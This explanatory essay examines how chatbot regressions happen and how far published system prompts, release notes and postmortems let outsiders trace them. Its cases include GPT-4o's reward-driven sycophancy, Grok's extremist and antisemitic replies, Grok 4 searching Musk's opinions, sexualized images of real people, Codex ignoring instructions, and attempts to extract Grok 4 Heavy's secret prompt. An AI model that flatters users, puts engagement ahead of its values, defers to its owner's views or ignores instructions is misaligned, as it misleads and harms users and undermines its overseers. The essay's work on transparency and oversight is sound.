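# Public system prompts and model release notes as responses to chatbot regressions

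## What can change in a chatbot, and which documents report it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is a product built around a language model, which produces the text. The company adds written instructions, tools for search and memory, and software that decides how to handle each message. Companies revise the model and these other parts, often without changing the product's name. When an update makes the chatbot behave worse, the change is called a regression. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. In May 2025 Grok misbehaved after a change to its instructions. Both companies promised more openness. How much that openness can help depends on which part of a chatbot changes and which document, if any, covers that part.

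OpenAI makes ChatGPT and reports changes to it mainly through release notes, which are dated public lists of changes to a product or model. xAI makes Grok and posts Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic makes Claude and has published dated versions of Claude's instructions since August 2024.

### One message, step by step

A chatbot may use a router, software that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained this router continuously, on signals such as how often users switched models by hand, so the same question could go to a different model some weeks later. On the paid Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's help page, the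 Instant setting no longer moves complex requests up to longer thinking, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. OpenAI also warns business customers that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive.

The company places a system prompt before the parent's question, with instructions for how the chosen model should behave. Its main block is the core prompt, which for Claude runs to thousands of words. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page with an Indonesian title and English text, includes a passage on this case. Claude should ask for the child's age and weight if the parent gives neither, and should not give a dose from memory if it cannot find the product's label.

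A system prompt can be changed faster than a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to curb its sycophancy. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Prompts therefore tend to collect fixes for habits that remain after training. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) gives the name "hot fix" to one such line, which tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig guesses that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late, but the prompt gives no history of the line to confirm either explanation.

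Chatbots also receive blocks of instructions, after the core prompt, for whichever features are switched on, such as web search, memory or file creation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations. The published prompt no longer mentioned the tool, but the model described rules for its use and located them in separate blocks. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index to its prompt pages, confirms that chats with web search turned on use versions of the prompt that those pages leave out. Such instructions can make up much of a product. Willison noted in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that the study mode OpenAI launched for ChatGPT in July 2025 ran, by the company's own description, on custom system instructions.

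Anthropic may also insert a reminder during the conversation when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into types) flags something or another condition is met. The Opus 5 prompt lists six of these reminders by name, including a cyber warning and a reminder for long conversations, which Anthropic appends to the user's message. The public page does not include the reminders' full wording.

Default settings also affect the answer, especially how long a reasoning model thinks before it replies. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking levels because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered a third, the Extended level, by mistake, so people who had chosen extended reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the level 25 days later, on 4 February. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record this in an entry dated the day of the restoration.

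A chatbot's answer comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn input text into output text. Companies keep changing the weights through post-training, which follows the initial training on text and shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. This doesn't require any change to the system prompt. OpenAI first tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training shifts the weights to make higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals may measure correctness, safety, or whether users like the reply, and their relative importance shapes the model's behavior. The April 2025 update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes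 together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

A model's name does not reliably identify its weights. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year without changing its name. More recently, it updated GPT-5.6 Sol, also under the same name, to give more focused answers and to offer a correction when simply agreeing would not help.

The last part that can change is the serving system, the code and hardware that carry text to the model and return its answer. In September 2025, Anthropic traced a period of poor answers to three faults in this system (InfoQ, 2025). One fault misrouted requests and affected 16% of those meant for the model Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted output for several days, and a third, in a compiler, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Inspecting every version of the prompt, or even the model's weights,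 would not have revealed these faults.

### What companies publish

The most direct document is the text of the system prompt. A single copy shows what instructions a model receives, but finding out whether they changed requires dated versions and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two texts. Anthropic's Opus 5 page has three versions, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The passage on children's medicine first appears in the second version. Anthropic prints each version in full but doesn't mark or explain the new lines, so Willison built an automated history that checks the pages daily and summarizes every diff.

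Release notes describe a change, in widely varying detail, but mostly omit the prompt text or training behind it. In its entry of 25 April 2025, on the update that proved sycophantic, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o "more proactive". In January 2026 it announced a new personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, intended to make the tone more conversational, but did not include the wording. It was more specific about routing on 3 October 2025, when it said that some conversations showing acute distress would now go to GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI's separate *ChatGPT release notes* mostly cover product features, such as slides and payment methods, and which model serves which plan. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps likewise list launches and features.

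A system card is a safety report that a company issues with a model. OpenAI writes them for what it calls "big new launches", and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions that the company issued one with its latest flagship. A retrained model that keeps its old name may therefore reach users without a system card.

A behavior specification describes how a company wants its models to act. OpenAI last revised its specification, the Model Spec, in August 2026. A specification is a useful standard for judging a chatbot but weak evidence of how the chatbot actually behaves. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic update.

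A postmortem is a company's published account of what went wrong in an incident and why. It can cover any part of the system and is usually the most informative of these documents, but it is published last, and only for failures that the company has recognized and chosen to explain.

The table shows whether a reader of each document could learn of a change in each part of a chatbot, with an example from a postmortem where one exists.

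| Part that changes | Dated prompt versions | Release notes | System card | Behavior specification | Postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes, if the company logs the update | Yes, at a big launch | No, aims only | Yes (user-rating signal, 2025) |
| Core prompt | Yes, word for word, for the version published | Sometimes, mostly without the wording | Unlikely | No | Yes (a word limit, 2026) |
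| Feature and tool blocks | Only if the company publishes them | The feature, seldom its instructions | Unlikely | No | Possible |
| Reminders during a chat | For Claude, the names only | Possible | Unlikely | No | Possible |
| Router | Only if the prompt mentions it | Sometimes | Its design at launch | No | Possible |
| Default settings | No | Sometimes, and perhaps late | Unlikely | No | Yes (reasoning effort, 2026) |
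| Serving software | No | Possible | Unlikely | No | Yes (misrouted requests, 2025) |

If a company retrains a model and leaves its prompt alone (the top left cell), the diff between the old and new prompts is empty, however much the behavior has shifted. A line in the prompt may hint at a habit in the weights, as the ban on "honestly" does, but it doesn't show when or why the habit began. If a line is removed, the company may have trained the habit away or stopped minding it, and the diff doesn't show which.

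### Three tests of outside detection

Outsiders can "detect" a harmful change in three senses. In the weakest sense, they notice the change, which means establishing that the chatbot behaves differently from before. In a stronger sense, they also trace the difference to a cause, such as a new prompt line or a retrained model. In the third sense, they detect the change in time, doing both before it has done much harm.

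Users can't easily tell when a chatbot has changed, because the same model gives different answers to the same question and users' own moods and tasks vary. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user of the coding tool Codex reported that GPT-5.4 had suddenly become hard to control and that GPT-5.5 behaved normally on the same project. The user did not know whether the cause was a regression, a routing issue or some other change in the model, and had no way to find out. One person's run of bad results does not prove that anything changed.

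Companies with full access also struggle to identify regressions. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed weeks of complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed that on 7 April. A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. A prompt line capping the length of answers, which hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, was in place from 16 to 20 April. Users noticed something early on, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to tell from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It found the effect of the prompt line only by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic itself traced the bug and the prompt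 line, and it published its account after fixing all three problems.

How soon a notice must appear to be useful depends on the change. OpenAI started rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. A notice as late as the one about thinking time would have been useful only as a historical record.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Outsiders can likewise check only some of the companies' promises. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each one. Anyone can check the release notes to see whether an entry lists limitations. OpenAI also promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as launch-blocking, meaning that they would stop a release until fixed. Outsiders cannot check this, because launches that the company stops leave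 no public trace, and when a bad update ships, reviewers may have overruled a warning or never had one.

Outsiders can only partly check promises to publish. xAI has promised to post every change to Grok's system prompt in a public GitHub collection. Anyone can read the changes posted there, but confirming that none are missing requires separate evidence of the prompt that Grok actually runs. In July 2025 that evidence came from xAI itself, which published a postmortem blaming a piece of prompt text that Willison could not find anywhere in the published history. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates is hard to check for the same reason. Readers can assess the announcements that appear, but they can discover that one is missing only if somebody first notices the change by other means.

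## What did xAI promise to publish, and did it match what Grok ran?

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions after two prompt edits that, by its own account, it had not authorized.

### The edits of February and May 2025

Grok is a chat assistant on grok.com and in mobile apps. It also replies through the account @grok on X, Elon Musk's social network, where users tag it in public threads to check a claim or settle an argument.

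In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok had stopped naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation because an edit to its system prompt made it ignore sources that accused either man. xAI reversed the edit and, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Some later accounts, including the Future of Life Institute's safety index page *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), misdate the episode to February 2024.

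xAI did not publish its prompts at that time, though it did not hide them either. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, told a critic that the company left them unprotected on purpose, because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". His post has since disappeared from X, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes it from a screenshot.

The second edit was much more obvious. On 14 May 2025, @grok's replies on unrelated subjects began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim about the killing of white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Other users had asked about a dog, a wrestling match or the renaming of a streaming service. New York Times reporter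 Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

Before xAI confirmed that the system prompt was the cause, two outside computer scientists had pointed to it, because editing it is the fastest way to change a chatbot's output if one doesn't care what else changes. Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a purported copy of the new instruction, but a model can invent such text, and nobody outside xAI had an official copy to compare it with.

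### Publication, review and monitoring

xAI's explanation came late on 15 May, after more than a day of unanswered questions from reporters. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had changed the prompt of the @grok bot so that it would give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not name the person. Nor did it explain how someone could make such an edit unnoticed, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out.

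xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the public would be able to give feedback there on every change. xAI also promised to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", since whoever made the May edit had got around the existing code review. Finally, it promised to set up a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

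xAI's promise to publish its prompts depends heavily on its promise to review changes to them. If xAI had already been posting its prompts by hand in May, an employee who slipped an edit past code review would have been unlikely to copy it to the public page. Readers would have seen the old, harmless text while Grok talked about South Africa. Posting by hand shows the changes a company is willing to acknowledge, but unauthorized changes would appear only if the public copy came automatically from the prompt the chatbot is running.

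### What the repository held

xAI opened the collection, a GitHub repository named grok-prompts, on 16 May 2025. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese article that reproduces the first files, lists prompts for the chat assistant, for the research feature DeepSearch, for "Grok Explain" (a feature that explains posts on X) and for the @grok bot. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report from The Verge, picks out an instruction to be "extremely skeptical". Heise found mostly technical directions and no evidence of an attempt to steer Grok's opinions.

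The files are templates that software fills in for each conversation, depending on settings. In the chat assistant's file, the line telling Grok that it can search the web appears unless a setting called "disable_search" is on, and a passage about memory appears only if "enable_memory" is on. A reader can therefore see every version that the template can produce, but not which one a given user received.

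By November 2025 the repository had grown. The Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regular releases and listed prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, Grok Explain and the bot. It also listed "injected prefix prompts", text that xAI places before the instructions of outside developers who build on Grok. Publishing this text mattered because those developers might otherwise have assumed that the model received only what they wrote. The license let anyone inspect and reuse the files.

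The repository did not cover changes to the model itself, and there was already reason to suspect that some had been made. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer criticized Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation. xAI had withdrawn the February instruction by then and said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output, but it has no direct evidence for either, and the difference could also be normal variation. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these other means of control.

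### July 2025: a published suspect and an unpublished one

The repository's first serious test came less than two months after it opened. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The company then changed the published prompt, telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated. PolitiFact dates the change to that weekend, while an expert quoted in Fortune (2025) dates it to Monday 7 July. On Tuesday 8 July, @grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind extreme left-wing activism.

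In that day's Fortune article, Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, linked Grok's rightward turn to the new prompt. Willison also guessed that the two new lines were the root of the problem. xAI seemed to suspect the same, because it removed the "politically incorrect" line in a GitHub update that Tuesday evening, according to another Verge report copied by TechYes.

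Four days later the company gave a different explanation. In a statement reproduced on the personal page *Groks instructies*, it blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning a change to the software that prepares the model's input. It said the update had brought deprecated code back into use for 16 hours and made the bot susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

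xAI said that it had found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of the instructions and check whether the behavior persists. It named three. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, a bot under these orders would tend to join in, and xAI concluded that they had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values.

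xAI traced the worst episode in Grok's history to instructions that had never appeared in its published prompts. Willison searched the history of those prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it.

There are reasons both to doubt and to believe xAI's account. The explanation was convenient because it blamed a leftover piece of code rather than a line that xAI had deliberately added days after Musk advertised an improvement. But it was also embarrassing, because it meant that the published prompts had been incomplete. The Grok 4 prompt also supports xAI's account. As The Decoder noted, the prompt for the new model, which xAI released on 9 July, still permitted "politically incorrect" statements after xAI had withdrawn that permission from Grok 3. Leaving the line in would have been reckless if it alone could produce MechaHitler. However, Grok 4 was a different model and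 may have handled the same words differently.

The programmer Ian Bicking raised an objection that applies to both explanations. Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so even if the prompt set off Grok's behavior, Grok's susceptibility reflects a looser approach to safety at xAI. If Bicking is right, readers of even a complete set of prompt diffs would find the trigger but miss the weakness in the model that made it dangerous.

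Outsiders could not settle the matter, because repeating xAI's ablations would have required the old model, the full text it received and the threads it was answering. The published diff showed a real change with suggestive timing and wording, but observers may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Why a hand-kept copy drifts

The mismatch could have arisen without any intent to deceive. When someone tags @grok, software selects a template, sets its switches, adds the thread and anything else the code calls for, and sends the result to the model. Posting the template on GitHub is a separate job, and in July 2025 a person had to do it by hand. The bot works equally well whether or not anyone does this, so the public copy can be late or lack a file that nobody thought to post.

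Willison called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever new prompts went live. This would prevent late or forgotten updates. It would also reveal an unauthorized edit to a template, such as the one in May, as long as the employee who made it could not turn off the automatic updates.

An automatic copy of the official template might not have caught the July failure. If old code added the three lines after the software had loaded the template, an automatic copy would have left them out, just as the manual copy did. To catch such additions, xAI would have to publish the assembled instructions as the model receives them, with users' own words removed. xAI promised less, saying that it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the bot's new prompt. According to The Decoder,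 the revised prompts told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X.

### Grok 4 and its published fixes

The repository worked much better a few days later, on another problem that users found first. Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Users could see this because the product displayed its searches, and Willison recorded one query for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza. Grok did not search for Musk's opinions when asked about the best type of mango.

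The published prompt did not explain why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. It told the model to seek sources representing all sides of a contentious topic and did not tell it to consult Musk. xAI said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. A second fault had a similar origin. When asked for its surname, Grok 4, which had none, searched the web and returned the "MechaHitler" meme that its predecessor had started.

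This time xAI published the fixes as commits, the dated changes that make up a GitHub history. One added the sentence "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, in a separate file, added instructions not to trust outside sources about the model's own identity and to avoid searching on that subject. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, presumably because the first wording had left a loophole.

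The most informative line was a comment from the developers that, according to The Decoder (2025), was in the updated prompt by 13 July. In it, they explained that basing answers on Musk's public statements was not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Prompt histories seldom contain such comments. This one gave the reason for the edit, marked it as temporary, and alerted readers to a coming change in the model's weights that the repository would not record.

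Even here, outsiders had to trust xAI that the published prompt was the one Grok ran. They could check whether Grok stopped searching for Musk's views, but either the published fix or an unannounced change elsewhere could have that effect.

### The dispute over Grok 4 Heavy

Grok 4 Heavy, a version that spends longer on each question, cost $300 a month in July 2025. That month Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, shared a report from an anonymous subscriber who had asked Heavy for its system prompt. After about a minute and a half, Heavy replied that it could not show the prompt. It also answered yes when asked whether it had instructions to keep the prompt secret. At other times it began to print the text and then stopped. This looked like a reversal, because xAI had claimed to leave its prompts unprotected on principle.

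Willison reported the story on 12 July and then added two updates. In the first, he offered a more innocent explanation, that the website may have failed to display the angle-bracket tags Grok's prompt seems to contain. Another user had obtained what looked like the prompt by asking for the tags in a different form. In the second, Willison questioned that result, because Heavy can run searches while it works and might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt online and printed that.

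Nobody outside xAI has resolved the question. Heavy's own "yes" is weak evidence. The text the other user obtained is hardly better if it may have come from the web, possibly from xAI's own repository. Both sides could have checked their claims against an official file for Heavy, but the Future of Life Institute's list from that November has no separate entry for it.

### No updates after November 2025

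On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, where the company now calls itself SpaceXAI, still showed that grok-prompts was last updated on 18 November 2025. But the same page showed changes on 10 September 2026 to the code for X's feed and to Grok Build, a coding tool.

GitHub's "updated" date almost certainly marks the last time someone at xAI uploaded a change. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* recorded 4,135 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in May 2026. By September the repository had 4,449, but the date had not changed, so new stars don't appear to affect it. xAI could have moved its chat prompts elsewhere, but its descriptions of its other eight public repositories don't mention such a move.

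The last update came a day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), so it may well have delivered that model's prompt. If so, the prompt was still late for some users. xAI's launch announcement disclosed a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November, when the company sent early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of the traffic on grok.com, X and the mobile apps. xAI had promised only to publish prompts, not to announce model updates, so the rollout broke no commitment. But users had no way to tell that a change in Grok's answers during those two weeks came from a new model.

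xAI has since followed Grok 4.1 with at least one newer model, Grok 4.2. Could it have run on the prompts of November 2025? Probably not. The page *Grok 4.2* describes a prompt, extracted by outsiders, in which Grok leads a team of agents named Harper, Benjamin and Lucas and has a tool for sending them messages. Extracted text can be incomplete or wrong, but these instructions suit a product that works quite differently from the ones on the November list. The likelier explanation is that xAI kept writing prompts and stopped posting them.

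xAI does not seem to have publicly explained the gap. When it promised in May 2025 to publish its prompts, Platformer called the plan "a welcome step forward, if the company sticks with it". That month The Verge listed xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies that made their system prompts public. In a 2026 post on Claude Opus 4.7, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products.

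As far as outsiders can see, the promise of public feedback has fared no better. Readers can't comment on changes they never see, and in September 2026 the repository had 66 open issues (comments or complaints) and 27 open pull requests (proposed edits). Those figures leave out any that xAI had closed, so they don't prove that it ignored its readers.

xAI did publish some newer prompts in July 2026, for Grok Build. Users had found that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers, in one case including passwords and private documents. As Willison recounts, xAI disabled the uploads and released the tool's whole source code, with its main system prompt inside.

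This release is in one respect stronger evidence than grok-prompts, because anyone can run Grok Build from the published code, and the tool then sends the prompt in those files. xAI could still add text on its own servers, as it does with the injected prefixes. The release was also a single commit, so readers can't see what had changed before it, and it covered a coding tool rather than the chat assistant or the @grok bot. One of its prompts, for the helper agents the tool can start, forbids revealing the system prompt to the user.

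### Evidence on the other two promises

Outsiders cannot see xAI's internal reviews, so they must judge them by the changes that get released. The July 2025 failure was a poor sign. xAI said in its statement that it follows standard procedures before releasing changes to @grok, so the faulty update either skipped or passed them. It could also have passed the review promised in May without anyone breaking a rule, because that promise concerned edits to the prompt, and the July update was a change to code that happened to alter the prompt. A reviewer looking for suspicious wording might have found no new wording.

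xAI's later policy documents do not repeat the promises. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) listed the kinds of information that it might publish, including benchmark results and employee surveys, and left out system prompts. The framework that replaced it in June 2026, from xAI (2026), contains no commitment to publish prompts, no rule on reviewing edits to them and no mention of a team on duty at all hours. Both documents deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so the omissions don't amount to a withdrawal, and xAI may keep up the practices without writing them down there. It does count system prompts among its safeguards in both. By its own reckoning, then, an edit to a prompt can weaken a safety measure, and neither framework obliges it to tell the public.

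There is somewhat more evidence about monitoring. In its 2025 framework, xAI said that it watches Grok's public interactions on X and responds rapidly to risks, and the 2026 version lists alerts based on public comments there. Some such system plainly exists, but it is less clear how well it works. xAI noticed the antisemitic replies on the morning of 8 July 2025, yet the update behind them stayed live for 16 hours in total. The May incident, which happened before the promised team existed, lasted several hours, though two incidents allow only a crude comparison. In its July apology, quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI thanked X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem, so its own monitoring had not identified it alone.

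A longer failure followed in early 2026, when users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cites an estimate by the nonprofit Centre for Countering Digital Hate that 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and that when someone tricks Grok into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". xAI restricted image editing in mid-January. In early February, Reuters still got sexualized images from Grok after warning it that the people shown had not consented, according to GDN Online. GDN Online also reports that a British member of parliament suing xAI has cited Grok's prompt text on adult content.

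MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that xAI ignored warnings from staff. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, a monitoring team would not have been enough, because the people who saw the problem could not stop it.

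## What does Anthropic publish of Claude's system prompts, and what does it leave out?

Anthropic started publishing Claude's system prompts nine months before xAI opened its repository, and no regression prompted it. On 26 August 2024 it added the prompts of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its online documentation. Each was dated 12 July 2024, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024), and Anthropic promised to update the page with future changes. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced the plan on X. The text was hardly a secret by then, because the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell had explained Claude's prompt in public that March.

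The first prompts explained some of Claude's odder habits. One instruction had Claude act as if it were completely face blind, so that it would never identify a person from a photograph. Another told it not to begin answers with "Certainly", presumably because it had been doing so too often.

### How the pages have changed

Anthropic at first kept all the prompts on one page. In October 2025 it still printed the changes between versions in bold, so readers could find them without a diff. By 2 September 2026, when Willison checked, it had replaced the single page with an index and a page for each model. The page for at least one older model still uses bold type, but the page for Opus 5 does not. Some pages hold several dated versions. The one for Haiku 4.5 has prompts from 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026, and Opus 4's prompt changed twice. These dated versions are especially useful for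 finding the cause of a regression, because they record new instructions for a model whose name stayed the same.

For a time Anthropic seemed to rule out further entries of this kind. In August 2026 it said on the Japanese version of its index that every model since the Claude 4.6 generation was a single fixed snapshot and so had only one entry. The reasoning is odd, since a company can change a model's prompt without changing its weights. The explanation was missing from the English index by 27 October, and Anthropic added a second entry for Opus 5 on 30 October.

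By then, Opus 5's published prompt was out of date. The July version lists Fable 5 among Anthropic's most recent models, but the prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September. Either Opus 5 was giving users outdated product information for two months, or Anthropic updated the prompt without logging the change.

### New text without reasons

Anthropic doesn't explain its edits, so readers of the Opus 5 page can't tell whether a change was a response to complaints, to Anthropic's own tests or to something else. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic was telling Claude not to answer a question about voting by pointing to the candidate or party associated with a user's personal characteristics. Ten days later it relaxed that wording and added a long passage on helping people decide how to vote. Claude may now name a candidate who fits the user's stated views, but it may not name a party or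 fill out a ballot.

A smaller edit on the same day is harder to interpret. In the October version, Anthropic described Fable as having additional safety measures for "biology, cybersecurity, and LLM R&D", the last meaning research and development on language models. The November version, which introduces Fable 5.2, mentions only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have withdrawn a safeguard, replaced it with another or just shortened the sentence. Readers can't tell which from the page, but the omission gives them good reason to ask the company.

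Anthropic sometimes gives a reason elsewhere. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model for approved organizations, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed these, along with some weaknesses in child safety. This disclosure is unusually useful because it identifies both a regression and its remedy. Someone reading only the prompt pages would have learned of neither. Fable 5.1's prompt contains specific rules on self-harm, such as not suggesting that people hold ice cubes as a substitute, but the prompt doesn't indicate which rules, if any, compensate for a weakness in the model's weights.

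The disclosure also matters to people who never use Anthropic's own apps, because Anthropic's prompt updates don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A developer who built a chatbot on Fable 5 would therefore have gotten the regression without the prompt that largely dealt with it. Unless Anthropic had another remedy in place, the developer would have had to write a similar prompt.

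### Tools, other products and ended conversations

The largest known omission is the instructions for Claude's tools. In May 2025 Anthropic published the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and a much fuller copy leaked within days. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, found that the leaked text began with the published material and continued with instructions for one tool after another. The web search instructions alone came to 6,471 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Breunig put the whole prompt at about 23,000 tokens, so the search instructions made up more than a quarter of it.

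Much of this unpublished text set policy. Claude could quote at most one passage from its sources in each response, and the quotation had to be shorter than 15 words. It could not reproduce song lyrics in any form, and it was never to apologize for or admit to copyright infringement, even if a user accused it.

Anthropic's pages also leave out the prompts for Claude Code and for Claude Cowork, an app for office work. So the prompt line that contributed to Claude Code's decline in April 2026 did not appear on them.

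Willison found that Fable 5.1's published prompt also leaves out the rules for ending a conversation. The published prompt for Fable 5 had allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic replaced this with advice to stay helpful, keep its self-respect and not become submissive. Yet Fable 5.1 described fuller rules to Willison than the old prompt had contained. It would try several times to redirect an abusive user, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continued. It would also end a chat on request, once the user had confirmed that they understood this was permanent. Anyone comparing only the two published prompts would have concluded that Anthropic no longer wanted Claude to end conversations.

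These rules closely resemble the ones in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the feature. That makes the model's account more believable, but Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so the model could have learned the rules from the announcement. However, a model needs some description of a tool to use it, so if the feature still works, Anthropic has probably moved the rules from the core prompt to a block that it doesn't publish.

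### The notice of November 2026

Anthropic only recently acknowledged that these pages leave out other versions of the core prompt. On 27 October 2026, its index described the prompts without any such qualification. By 29 November, more than two years after publication began, Anthropic had added a notice that, for current models, the published version is the one "used in some chats with web search turned off". Anthropic does not state how many chats use the published version or how far the others differ from it.

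Signs of this had appeared a year earlier. In October 2025, the published prompt for Sonnet 4.5 told Claude to search for current news without asking permission, while the one for Haiku 4.5 told Claude to suggest that the user turn on web search. Anthropic had apparently published the prompt for chats with search for Sonnet and the prompt for chats without it for Haiku, but it didn't mention that either model might have a second prompt.

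Because of the notice, an unchanged page is weaker evidence that the core prompt hasn't changed. If Claude's behavior shifts while its published prompt stays the same, Anthropic may still have edited the core prompt that the affected users receive.

Outsiders ran into this difficulty in May 2026, when Claude kept telling people to go to bed. In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of reports of this on Reddit, including one from a user whom Claude often told to rest at about 8:30 in the morning. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested that the cause might be a hidden system prompt, or that Claude was wrapping up because the conversation was near its maximum length. The Stanford bioengineer Jan Liphardt suspected phrases picked up from the training data. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit a "character tic"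 and hoped to fix it in future models, which suggests that the cause was in the weights.

The published prompts could not rule out that Anthropic had told Claude to talk about sleep. Anyone could have checked this quickly if they had every prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article did not mention Anthropic's published prompts and instead gave xAI as an example of a company that publishes its prompts.

### Reminders in long chats

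The reminders Anthropic inserts during a conversation first drew wide attention in autumn 2025, when users complained that Claude became cold and critical partway through long chats. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, blamed a "long conversation reminder" that users could read in Claude's displayed reasoning. Its instructions were to skip flattery, look for flaws in the user's ideas and watch for signs of mania or psychosis.

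Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a post on a blog about relationships with chatbots, dates one such episode to early September 2025. It is a poor source because part of it is written in the chatbot's voice and it identifies the model as Sonnet 4.5, whose official identifier carries a later date, 29 September.

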